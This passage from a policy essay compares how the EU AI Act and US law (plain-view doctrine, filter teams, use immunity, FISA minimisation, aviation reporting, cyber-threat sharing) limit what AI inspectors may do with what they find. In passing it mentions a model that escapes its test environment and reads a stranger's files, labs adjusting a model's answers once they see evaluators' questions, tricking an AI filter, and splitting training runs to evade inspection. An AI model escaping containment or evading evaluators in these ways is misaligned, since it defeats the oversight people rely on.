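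A company has more reason to worry about commercial discoveries, because the Commission, which evaluates its model, can also investigate it for abusing a dominant position. Article 78 clearly restricts disclosure to outsiders, but it is less clear whether it would stop AI Office staff from mentioning a suspicious contract to colleagues in the competition department. A company that fears this could be slower to hand over safety records too.

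### Sharing with other authorities

Article 78 does not affect existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, or duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Unlike the OPCW's rules, which require the state's consent, Article 78 does not generally require the company's consent.

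The three discoveries at the imagined compute site would therefore be treated differently. The training method is the most clearly protected, as a trade secret, though it could still reach a foreign regulator under a confidentiality agreement. The treatment of the fraud messages is less clear, because Article 78 does not create a general power to send them to a securities regulator but would not override a separate law that required someone to report them.

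Evaluators may first struggle to get access to the classified workload, before any question arises of how they may use what they find. The text of the Act in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws, does not affect member states' responsibilities for national security. A government could invoke this to keep evaluators away from the 3,000 chips.

The AI Act connects confidentiality with cooperation, but mainly cooperation between regulators. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among national and EU authorities. National regulators may share more information if they trust the recipient to keep it secret. But each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak, so sharing that helps regulators can also make inspected companies more guarded.

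The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, which again raises the problem of pay and future employment. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must follow security procedures and keep what they learn secret, and a company may object to an expert who is not independent. But the procedural regulation sets no waiting period before an expert may join a rival lab. It also doesn't require the expert to report the move, although lawyers with access to a case file must report theirs.

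### Who can check on the evaluators

The proof problem from *Deutsche Bahn* is in one respect worse under the AI Act. A company's lawyers can follow inspectors during a dawn raid and note what they read, but the Commission may require the company to disable any logging that would track the Commission's access to the model during an AI evaluation. It may do so only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

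This power is justified because a company that could see each test question might work out what the evaluators suspected and adjust the model's answers before they had finished. But the same logs could show that evaluators had searched for something outside the stated purpose, and without them a company would have trouble proving it.

The Commission could keep its own log of every query and file, locked against later changes, and let a court examine it in a dispute. The company would not see the tests while they were under way, and a judge would still have better evidence than the Court had in *Deutsche Bahn*. The procedural regulation does not require such a log.

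## American criminal law: evidence of one offence found while looking for another

In the United States, officials looking for evidence of one crime may usually seize evidence of another if they come across it, and prosecutors may use it at trial. Courts call this the plain-view rule. The officer must be in the place lawfully, have lawful access to the object, and have good reason to think, without searching further, that it is evidence of a crime. The European Commission, by contrast, may treat such a find only as a lead.

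American courts also give less weight to what the officer hoped to find. In *Horton v. California* (1990), a police sergeant had a warrant to search for stolen property, including three rings, but he also wanted to find the weapons used in the robbery. He found the weapons but none of the stolen property, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the weapons as evidence. It reasoned that the warrant limited where he could look and for how long, so his motives did not matter. On that reasoning, briefing inspectors about a second suspicion would not by itself make their findings unusable.

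The requirement that an object look incriminating at once limits what police may do. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), an officer searching a flat for a gunman saw an expensive stereo and moved part of it to read the serial number. The Court held that moving it was a separate search and that the officer did not have a good enough reason for it.

### When a regulator finds a crime

The plain-view rule grew out of police searches, but regulators can also find evidence of crimes. In 1982 police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a New York law that let them inspect vehicle dismantlers without a warrant. Burger told them he had neither a licence nor the required record of his vehicles. The officers checked the numbers on cars and parts, found some were stolen, and arrested him.

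The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the inspection in *New York v. Burger* (1987). The Court said that an inspection scheme is not unconstitutional simply because an officer enforcing it may discover evidence of other crimes. It also found no constitutional problem in police officers, rather than a regulator's staff, carrying out the inspection. The dissent objected that the New York law authorised searches meant solely to uncover crimes, and that the government may not use an inspection scheme for that purpose. New York's highest court took a similar view in *People v. Scott* (1992) and refused to follow *Burger* under the state's own constitution.

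*Burger* may not apply to AI labs, because it covers only "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted just four that it had recognised: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. A licensing law for AI developers might add a fifth, but an inspector would be safer with a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required one for workplace-safety inspections. The agency could get it without suspecting the business of anything, by showing that it followed reasonable standards in choosing which workplaces to inspect. The Court added that it would judge other inspection laws by their enforcement needs and their privacy guarantees. Limits on what AI inspectors may act on could therefore help an inspection law survive a challenge in court, whether or not they make companies more willing to cooperate.

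Suppose the inspector at the imagined compute site is a federal official with a warrant to read the cluster team's messages, and she sees the finance executive's request to keep quiet until the share sale. If the message is incriminating on its face, she can probably give it to prosecutors. If she would have to study the company's accounts to see anything wrong, the plain-view rule would not let her open them. The training method is not evidence of a crime, so the rule does not let her seize it, though it doesn't stop her from remembering it. Congress could still tell her to ignore the fraud, because the rule permits officials to act on what they find but does not require them to.

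The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, restrains the government and its agents, not private auditors acting on their own. If a company hires an auditor and she takes the executive's messages to the police, she may break her contract, but she does not violate the Constitution. A confidentiality clause also can't stop a court from ordering her to hand over her notes. But an auditor might count as the government's agent if the law requires her to examine an AI lab and prescribes her methods. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal regulations.

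### Ten baseball players and a spreadsheet

The plain-view rule assumes that a search has physical limits. Officers looking for a stolen car, for example, have no reason to open a desk drawer. But a computer file can have any name and sit in any folder, so investigators say they must open every file to find what they are looking for, and everything they open is then in plain view.

American courts confronted this argument in a case about drug tests. Major League Baseball's players had agreed to anonymous testing to find out how common steroid use was, on the understanding that the results would stay confidential. A company called Comprehensive Drug Testing ran the programme. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s case note *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc* (2010), the federal government had been investigating Balco, a San Francisco-area laboratory, since August 2002 for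 allegedly supplying banned drugs to professional players. Investigators had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for suspicion, against ten players, according to Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Revises Ground Rules for Computer Searches* (2010).

Agents searched the testing company on 8 April 2004. Their warrant covered the records of those ten, but the data they took contained the names of hundreds of baseball players and of athletes in other sports. The warrant called for computer specialists to separate the relevant records first, but the lead investigator looked through the copied directory himself. The government argued that the other players' results had been in plain view as he scrolled through a spreadsheet.

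In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the government. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion also told judges what to demand in future before they approve a search of digital records:

- investigators should give up any reliance on plain view;
- specialists or an independent third party should separate the relevant data before investigators see it;
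- the government should be honest about the risk that someone will destroy the data, and about its earlier attempts to get it;
- the search method should be designed to find only what the warrant covers;
- the government should return or destroy the rest and tell the judge what it has kept.

The law professor Orin Kerr wrote in *How the Ninth Circuit Tried To End Plain View for Computer Searches*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the court had in effect abolished the plain view rule for computers. The Justice Department asked for a rehearing before all the court's judges. The court refused, but on 13 September 2010 it issued a revised opinion, *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc* (2010), in which the list appears only in a concurrence by Kozinski. Judges may follow a concurrence if it persuades them, but it does not bind them. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit En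 Banc Panel Affirms Fourth Amendment Principles* (2010) describes the change as the removal of "explicit and controversial restrictions". The court still ruled for the players and told judges to be more vigilant about digital searches.

By then newspapers had named several of the players. An order to return the records could not make anyone forget the names.

The players in the case had agreed to testing on a promise of confidentiality, but the people who made the promise had no power over federal prosecutors. An AI regulator that promises to keep a lab's records confidential has the same problem unless a statute also binds other agencies that might seek them. The regulator could also avoid keeping details it does not need. If the testing company had kept only a count of positive results, which was all the survey needed, the agents would have found no names to seize.

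### Letting someone else read the files first

Prosecutors often use a filter team of officials who take no part in the investigation. The team reads the seized files and passes on only what the investigators may see. Prosecutors use these teams mostly to keep confidential legal advice away from the people building a case. The baseball warrant included a similar safeguard, but it failed because the lead investigator didn't wait for the specialists.

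Judges have been uneasy about filter teams that belong to the same department as the investigators. In 2019 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, stopped a team that was reading a Baltimore law firm's emails. Agents had taken about 52,000 emails, nearly all unrelated to the client under investigation. The court held that a judge had to decide what was privileged, and it was troubled that prosecutors' colleagues were reading the files of the firm's other clients.

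At an AI lab, a filter team could read the messages from the cluster team and give the inspector only those about computing jobs. She would never learn of the fraud, but the filter team would, and it would need its own rule on whether to report it. The filter team would also learn the training method in her place, so an outsider would still know it. Software could do the filtering without a human reader, though Scher's concern about someone tricking the reviewing AI would also apply.

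A filter team can also withhold the evidence that the inspection was meant to find. Suppose it wrongly withholds one relevant document in five. If its errors are independent, inspectors will miss only one in 125 violations that left traces in three documents, but one in five that left a trace in a single document. Companies that break the rules on purpose will try to leave few traces. A filter team at a compute site would also need to understand how an operator could split one large training run into dozens of modest-looking jobs, or it might discard those logs as routine. The inspectorate will already be struggling to hire people with that knowledge.

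### Reading everything and using only part of it

Kerr has proposed limiting what investigators may do with the files they find, rather than what they see. He explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final version* that agents normally first go to a place and take the computers or copy the data, and later search the data electronically. Kerr (2015), in *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence*, accepts that agents must take too much at the first stage and may have to look through all of it at the second. But the warrant justifies holding the irrelevant files only as a means of finding the relevant ones. If agents use an irrelevant file for something else, he argues, the warrant no longer justifies having seized it, and the seizure is ordinarily unreasonable. He would let courts allow agents to use such a file to deal with an emergency it revealed.

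Oregon's Supreme Court adopted a rule of this kind in *State v. Mansor* (2018). In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the court accepted that broad computer searches are lawful and appropriate, but said the state should not benefit at trial from information the warrant did not authorise it to look for, unless another exception applies. Such a rule can exclude evidence of a serious crime. In this case, a father had told police that he looked online for advice on the day his baby stopped breathing. Police searched his computer and found that he had also searched for information about child abuse on earlier days. The court held that the warrant could properly cover only the day the baby stopped breathing, and the father's murder conviction was overturned.

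Kerr's approach suits AI inspections better than the plain-view rule. The inspector has to read code to check an operation count and read messages to learn whether staff hid a run. A rule that forbids her to look at anything else would be impossible to follow, since she can't tell what a file contains until she opens it. Under a use limit, she could read what she needed but couldn't act on the fraud messages. She could still act at once on a message saying that someone was using a released model to attack a power station.

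But many safety problems are not emergencies. An inspector might find that a lab falsified its safety tests a year ago for a model it has since withdrawn. Nobody is in immediate danger, but a regulator would want to know before trusting the lab's next tests. An AI statute could let inspectors use any information about the safety of the lab's models and restrict only what they do with the rest. It would have to define safety carefully, or inspectors could treat almost any misconduct as a safety issue by arguing that a dishonest company is an unsafe one.

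American prosecutors must give defendants any important evidence in their favour, a duty named after *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). In *Search Warrants for Digital Speech*, Folberg (2020) argues that this duty requires exhaustive searches of the data, which conflicts with limits on how the government searches and what it may use. An AI inspectorate that deleted or sealed everything outside its mandate could similarly deprive an accused engineer of a message showing that they had objected to the undeclared run. A use limit could reduce this problem by letting the engineer ask for material that the authorities may not use against them.

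Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal for AI. A criminal court can throw out evidence because prosecutors have to produce it in public and explain where it came from. But a ministry that passes an inspected company's training method to a favoured competitor never has to produce anything in court. The use limit would therefore protect the finance executive from prosecution much better than it would protect the inspected company from a competitor.

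### Immunity and Oliver North

Inspectors also learn things by asking people questions. Under the Fifth Amendment, a person can refuse to give testimony that might help convict them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can compel the person to answer by granting use immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the answers, or any evidence derived from them, against that person. The witnesses in *Kastigar* had wanted transactional immunity, which rules out any prosecution for the offence they describe. The Court decided that use immunity was enough because it leaves witnesses about as safe as if they had kept silent.

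Prosecutors can therefore still bring a case, but they carry a heavy burden of proof. Once defendants show that they testified under immunity, prosecutors must prove that all the evidence they want to use comes from a source wholly independent of that testimony.

Oliver North's case shows how hard that can be. North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, helped sell arms secretly to Iran and divert the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress wanted a public account quickly, so it gave him immunity, and in July 1987 he testified for six days on national television. The independent prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, had seen the danger, and his team sealed the evidence it had already gathered and tried to avoid news of the hearings. In 1989 a jury convicted North on three of twelve counts.

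In 1990 a federal appeals court set the convictions aside, chiefly because of the immunity. The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony, but several of their witnesses had watched it or read about it, and it might have refreshed or altered their memories of the same events. The court held that prosecutors were using the immunised testimony if they used a witness whose evidence it had shaped, even if they had never heard it themselves. It told the trial judge to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. At a hearing in 1991 North's former superior, Robert McFarlane, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and Walsh dropped the case.

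The difficulty grows with the number of witnesses. If prosecutors need ten witnesses and have a 90% chance of proving each one untainted, their chance of succeeding with all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if the outcomes are independent. In North's case they probably were not, because the same broadcasts had reached everyone.

Use immunity could help a regulator get information from an AI lab's staff that no document contains. An engineer who helped hide a training run might reveal where the logs are if her answers can't be used to prosecute her. The regulator could still use those answers to stop the run or withdraw the model, because the constitutional rule restricts only criminal cases. But prosecutors might never convict her, and might have to drop the case if her colleagues have heard her account. Congress made this problem worse in Oliver North's case by televising his immunized testimony.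 An inspectorate could reduce the risk by interviewing the engineer in private and forbidding everyone present to discuss the interview.

It could also preserve the computer records first, since a broadcast can't alter a log the way it can alter a witness's memory. If inspectors take a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs before the interview, they can later prove that nothing she said changed the contents. They would still have to show that her answers did not lead them to the particular log they relied on, so they would also need a dated record of their search plan.

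Immunity of this kind gives the company little protection. American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, and the privilege generally does not protect the contents of business records that people wrote voluntarily. The executive could ask for immunity before explaining his messages, but the messages would still be available to prosecutors. Wider protection would have to come from a statute, such as those that grant immunity to encourage people to report problems.

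### Surveillance data about the wrong people

American intelligence agencies collect information on a much larger scale about people they were not looking for. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, adopted in 2008, let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies could not target Americans, but they obtained messages between Americans and targets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the programme's rules each year.

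Minimisation procedures govern what happens to this material. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (NSA, 2024) sets out the rules for the NSA, which intercepts communications. The office that oversees the intelligence agencies has since released a newer set (ODNI, 2025). These are some of the main duties in the 2024 version.

| What an analyst has | What the agency must do |
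|---|---|
| Information about an American that is clearly irrelevant and not evidence of a crime | Destroy it at the earliest practicable point |
| Other foreign communications involving Americans | Normally keep them no longer than five years after the year's authorisation expires |
| A message sent entirely within the United States | Destroy it promptly, unless the director decides in writing that it meets one of a few exceptions |
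| Privileged legal advice about an American criminal charge | Keep it separate |
| Data from someone the agency should not have targeted | Destroy it, and revise or recall reports that used it |

Reports normally replace an American's name with a general description unless the recipient needs to know it. The agency may depart from the rules to respond to an immediate threat to life, but it must report doing so. It may also keep material it would otherwise have to destroy, provided the Justice Department advises in writing that a court case requires it. Access is then restricted mainly to people working on that case. This exception is one answer to Folberg's worry about losing evidence that helps a defendant.

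The U.S. Code requires minimisation procedures to let agencies keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement, even if it has no intelligence value. If a message sent entirely within the United States contains such evidence, the NSA may pass it to federal law enforcement with the names included. The NSA may normally keep the message for up to six months while investigators decide whether they need the original.

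Congress put separate limits on searching the data and on using it in court. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the FBI may not search the data solely to find evidence of a crime, except to counter a threat to life or serious injury or to meet its duties in litigation. Staff must write down the facts that justify each search for an American and, unless there is such a threat, get approval first. Another section bars prosecutors from using the data as evidence against an American in a criminal case unless the FBI had a court order to access it or the Attorney General decides that the case concerns national security or one of a list of serious crimes, which includes kidnapping, cybersecurity offences and transnational crime. No court may review the Attorney General's decision.

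At an AI lab, these rules would require the inspector to delete staff members' private conversations and remove names from her report, but would let her refer the fraud messages to prosecutors, which an OPCW inspector could not do. They would therefore protect bystanders more than the finance executive. An AI law could copy the duty to recall reports with less controversy. Inspectors who exceeded their mandate would have to trace every report that used the material and tell the recipients to stop using it.

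Stricter separation has caused its own problems. In 2002 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review overturned restrictions that the lower surveillance court had imposed through minimisation rules to keep prosecutors from directing intelligence investigations. Officials called this separation "the wall". The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that in August 2001 FBI staff had thought the wall barred more sharing than the written rules did, and had kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers. AI inspectors who face penalties for passing on too much, and none for passing on too little, could similarly withhold a warning about a dangerous model that the rules allow them to share.

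### Searching the same data again

Investigators can also return to stored data with a new suspicion. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists and later learned that some of the evidence came from Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), an appeals court held that the government had lawfully collected his messages with foreign targets, but that searching the stored data for information about him was a separate act that had to be reasonable in itself. In 2025 a trial court held that such a search generally requires a warrant, reasoning that the government could otherwise build up a store of communications and search it on demand.

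It was the first court to reach that conclusion, and the surveillance court had held the opposite in 2024. The trial judge still let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand because agents had followed approved procedures in good faith, and the case was on appeal again in March 2026. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that searches for Americans rose from 5,518 to 7,413.

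An AI inspectorate that keeps logs from many labs would face the same temptation. Years after copying files to check one training cap, inspectors could search them for evidence about prices, hiring or immigration, and AI tools make such searches easy. A use limit should therefore cover each new search of old records as well as the first reading. A duty to record search terms and reasons, like the FBI's, would help because a court could compare them with the mandate. The court would find it much harder to reconstruct why an inspector paused over a particular message.

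Congress let Section 702 lapse, and it was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Surveillance continues under orders already in force. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, so the programme can run until March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing in November to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups opposed renewal without major reforms, and have long sought a warrant requirement.

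The repeal also led commentators to ask whether communications companies would keep cooperating. They said the companies might lose their protection from customers' lawsuits, although the transition rules preserve it. In 2008 Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap in the law, and the surveillance court ruled that the order still bound it. The companies were mostly handing over other people's secrets. The operator of a compute site that rents chips to many AI developers would be in a similar position. It might readily admit inspectors if the law shielded it from its customers' claims, but the developers whose code was on those chips could still object.

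## Aviation reports and cyber-threat data: promising not to punish what is disclosed

A surveillance order compels a communications company to hand over data, but an order that pilots confess mistakes nobody else noticed would be almost impossible to enforce. To get this kind of information, governments have sometimes promised not to punish people for what they disclose. Since the 1970s, the United States has made such promises to people in aviation, and since 2015 it has made them to companies that share data about cyberattacks.

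People in aviation now send in more than 10,000 reports a month, while the main federal system for cyber-threat data lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

An inspected company weighs the risk of a leak against the penalty for refusing entry. Someone who volunteers information faces no penalty for staying silent, so they need some other reason to speak. They will disclose only if

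B > c + qL

Here B is what they gain by disclosing, c is the time and money disclosing takes, q is their estimate of the chance that someone will use the disclosure against them, and L is what they would then lose. A promise not to punish lowers q but not c, and it raises B only if it also offers a reward.

### Reporting to an agency that can't punish

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA ASRS Reports* explains that the government set up a reporting scheme after the investigation of the crash revealed how little the various parties in aviation told one another.

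The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend their licences, started the scheme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that the reports would go instead to NASA, the space agency, which can't fine pilots or take away their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the reason was that people would file more reports if another agency handled the raw data and kept everyone involved anonymous. NASA's part of the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), is open to air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees a hazard.

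Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff read the report and may call the reporter about missing information. They stamp the strip with the time, send it back as a receipt and keep no copy. Then they delete everything in the report that could identify the reporter or anyone else it names. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA after removing the names.

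This procedure partly solves a problem that the IAEA could not solve in Iran, where the government had no way to check what happened to inspectors' notes in Vienna. NASA mails the part of the report that identifies the pilot back to her. She still has to trust that NASA has not copied it, but the FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

The FAA promises people who report that it will not ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and that it will not use a report, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action. This protection works much like use immunity in a criminal trial, and a federal regulation backs it.

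The second promise is a waiver of penalties, and it applies even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine or suspend her if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that she is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
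- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. AOPA says pilots often file reports to get this waiver. Suppose a pilot drifts 400 feet above her assigned altitude and thinks there is a 10% chance that the controller's record will lead to an FAA case. If a suspension would cost her $20,000 in lost pay, a report that prevents it is worth about $2,000 to her. Writing the report might take half an hour.

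The waiver gives pilots the strongest reason to report mistakes that somebody else probably saw, which are the ones the FAA is most likely to hear about anyway. A pilot whose mistake nobody saw has little to gain personally from reporting it, other than getting the hazard fixed. The waiver is also less secure than the ban on using reports, because it is part of the FAA's enforcement policy, which the agency could change more easily than a regulation.

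### Flight data and airline committees

A second scheme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance, covers data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. Airlines analyse the data for patterns such as approaches that are too steep or too fast. Under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An FAA order, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), also prevents public disclosure of the information the agency receives.

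In this scheme, the airline makes one decision about disclosure, when it sets up the programme, rather than deciding after each flight. The equipment then records good and bad flights alike. Of the three aviation schemes, this one most resembles the automatic logs at a compute site. Its promise of protection covers the company as well as its staff, which matters because the company owns the data.

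Airlines, repair stations and other aviation businesses run the third kind of scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. The company, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement and appoint a committee to review what employees report. The committee can ask for a remedy such as extra training. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the aim is to find the precursors of accidents, because the accident rate is already low.

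An earlier version of the FAA's guidance, *AC 120-66A* (2000), allowed the agency to use these reports for enforcement if they seemed to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. A federal statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, limits the disclosure of reports and data from the airline committees and the flight-data programmes.

| Scheme | Who receives the information first | What the promise leaves out |
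|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Crimes and accidents |
| Flight Operational Quality Assurance | The airline | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (2000 guidance) | A committee of the company, the FAA and usually a union | Possible crimes, drugs, alcohol, intentional falsification |

An accident ends the protection of a NASA report even if the pilot made an honest mistake, whereas the exception for flight data depends on whether somebody broke the law or acted on purpose. NASA must pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. It sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the accidents. NASA leaves the names in both kinds of report. NASA ASRS gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of criminal activity and tells people not to send reports about it.

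A pilot therefore has to classify an event before she reports it. She usually can, because American rules define an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. AI has no equally settled definition of an accident. An engineer whose model escaped its test environment and read a stranger's files might not know whether that was an accident or a near miss, so a promise that depended on the answer would not reassure him much.

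### What the number of reports can show

NASA's system received about 400 reports a month when it was new. By 2023 it averaged 8,841 a month, about 22 times as many, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA ASRS's *CALLBACK*, a newsletter of lessons from the reports, has since reported generally more than 10,000 a month and a total of over 2.3 million.

These numbers show that people are willing to use the system on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that the promise of protection caused the growth, because NASA has handled reports confidentially since the system's early days and most of the growth came later. Flights have also increased, and people can now file online instead of by post. Companies may also send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, which would raise the count without anyone becoming more willing to report.

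The number of reports in a period is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. A rise could mean that people have become more open or that flying has become more dangerous, and a fall is just as ambiguous. Reports fell in 2025 at the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs action programmes for smaller operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counts 1,072 reports from 292 participating members in six months. The monthly number fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none.

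ACSF suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic may have pushed up the January figure, or that training and safety had improved, but it also says that fewer people may have bothered to report. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought the last explanation could be more likely because reports to other systems had stayed high, with NASA receiving about 11,000 a month. But NASA's reporters include airline crews and controllers as well as charter pilots, so its total could easily stay high even if safety had improved among charter operators.

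An airline that collects both flight data and pilots' reports could tell whether a fall in reports reflects better flying or less willingness to report. Suppose flight data show 50 altitude deviations in both January and June, but pilots' reports of deviations fall from 40 to 20. The flying has not improved, but pilots have become less willing to report. An AI inspectorate could likewise compare the number of incidents a lab's staff report with the number its monitoring software records. It would need only the two totals, so nobody would have to identify the engineers.

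Even a high reporting rate would not prove that flying was safer, because report counts don't measure whether anyone read the reports, found the hazards and removed them.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

A company under cyberattack often learns something that would help others, such as the address of the attacker's server or how a malicious file gets past security software. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 calls these facts cyber threat indicators and encourages companies to share them with the government and with one another. Without the Act, a company's lawyers might advise against sharing them. Customers could sue the company for monitoring their data, competitors who exchange information could break antitrust law, and a regulator could treat the disclosure as an admission of poor security.

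The Act addresses each of these fears. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for monitoring its systems or for sharing or receiving indicators, as long as the company followed the Act. Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators for cybersecurity purposes. A trade secret keeps its legal protection when a company shares it with the government, and the public cannot obtain the shared data through freedom of information requests. The Act does not require anyone to share information.

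It also contains a closed list of uses. Another part of *Title 6—Domestic Security* allows federal agencies to keep, disclose and use the shared data only:

- for cybersecurity;
- to identify a cyber threat, its source or a security weakness;
- to deal with a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm;
- to deal with a serious threat to a minor;
- to prevent, investigate or prosecute an offence arising from a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, or an offence under the laws on fraud and identity theft, espionage and censorship, or trade secrets.

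The reference to fraud covers only three sections of the criminal code, which deal mainly with false identity documents, stolen account details and computer crime. It doesn't cover securities fraud. A prosecutor might still argue that a plan to mislead investors was a specific threat of serious economic harm, so a closed list can leave room for argument. The finance executive's messages at the imagined compute site would probably not qualify for the Act's protection anyway, because they don't describe a cyber threat.

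Governments at every level also may not use the shared data to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. However, agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may use the data to inform the development or implementation of rules for information systems. For example, if the data show that hospitals keep making the same mistake, such an agency could write a better rule for all hospitals, but could not use the data to penalise one of them for something lawful.

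These limits matter more than the limits on aviation reports because far more officials see the data. To get the protection from lawsuits, a company that shares indicators with the government normally has to send them through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). That system must pass them automatically to the other agencies that the Act names, including the Justice Department, which prosecutes crimes. DHS hides the company's identity from other agencies unless the company agrees to reveal it. But the cyber law still lets prosecutors see the data and restricts how they use it, whereas NASA deletes names from ordinary aviation reports before the FAA sees them.

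### Fewer participants and fluctuating numbers

The DHS system, Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016 and is free to use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs it. The following figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). They combine indicators with defensive measures, which are ways to detect or block an attack.

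| Year | Items shared (millions) | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 18 | 87 |

Sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while all the legal protections were in force. The inspector general traced most of the fall to a single federal participant that had been supplying about 9 million items and stopped. An earlier report by the inspector general, quoted by The Record, attributed this to the agency's "unspecified security concerns". A federal agency doesn't worry about customers suing it or regulators fining it, so its departure is almost no evidence about whether the Act reassured private companies.

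The 2024 recovery is no better as evidence, because most of the items came from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

The number of participants outside the federal government, a more informative measure, fell from 252 in 2020 to 71 in 2023 and rose only to 87 in 2024. The law did not change in those years, so its protections were evidently not enough to keep companies in the system. A lack of written policies cannot explain the departures either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2018 that the seven agencies involved had final privacy guidelines, and reported in 2023 that all seven had developed the required policies and procedures.

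The inspector general blamed the decline partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supply data. The quality of the data probably mattered too. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. In December 2025 the inspectors general of seven agencies described similar problems in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The Commerce Department complained that many indicators came with too little context to show whether they were still relevant. A security team at the Treasury said it received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and had chosen to get its indicators through a commercial service instead. Energy Department officials reported that companies were tired of receiving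 so many indicators.

For the 2025 report, the inspector general's auditors asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all of them private, and they found the system useful and effective. People who answer such a request are more likely to be satisfied than those who have stopped using the system.

The Justice Department reported that some companies still feared that cooperating with law enforcement could bring trouble from regulators, and that some worried about antitrust law, although the Act addresses both risks. A statute does not lower q if the company's lawyers doubt or misread it.

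The figures also cover only one channel. The Act protects companies when they share with one another, and many do so through industry groups. The inspectors general concluded that sharing improved overall in 2023 and 2024. The DHS system may therefore have declined more because companies preferred other channels than because they were reluctant to share.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

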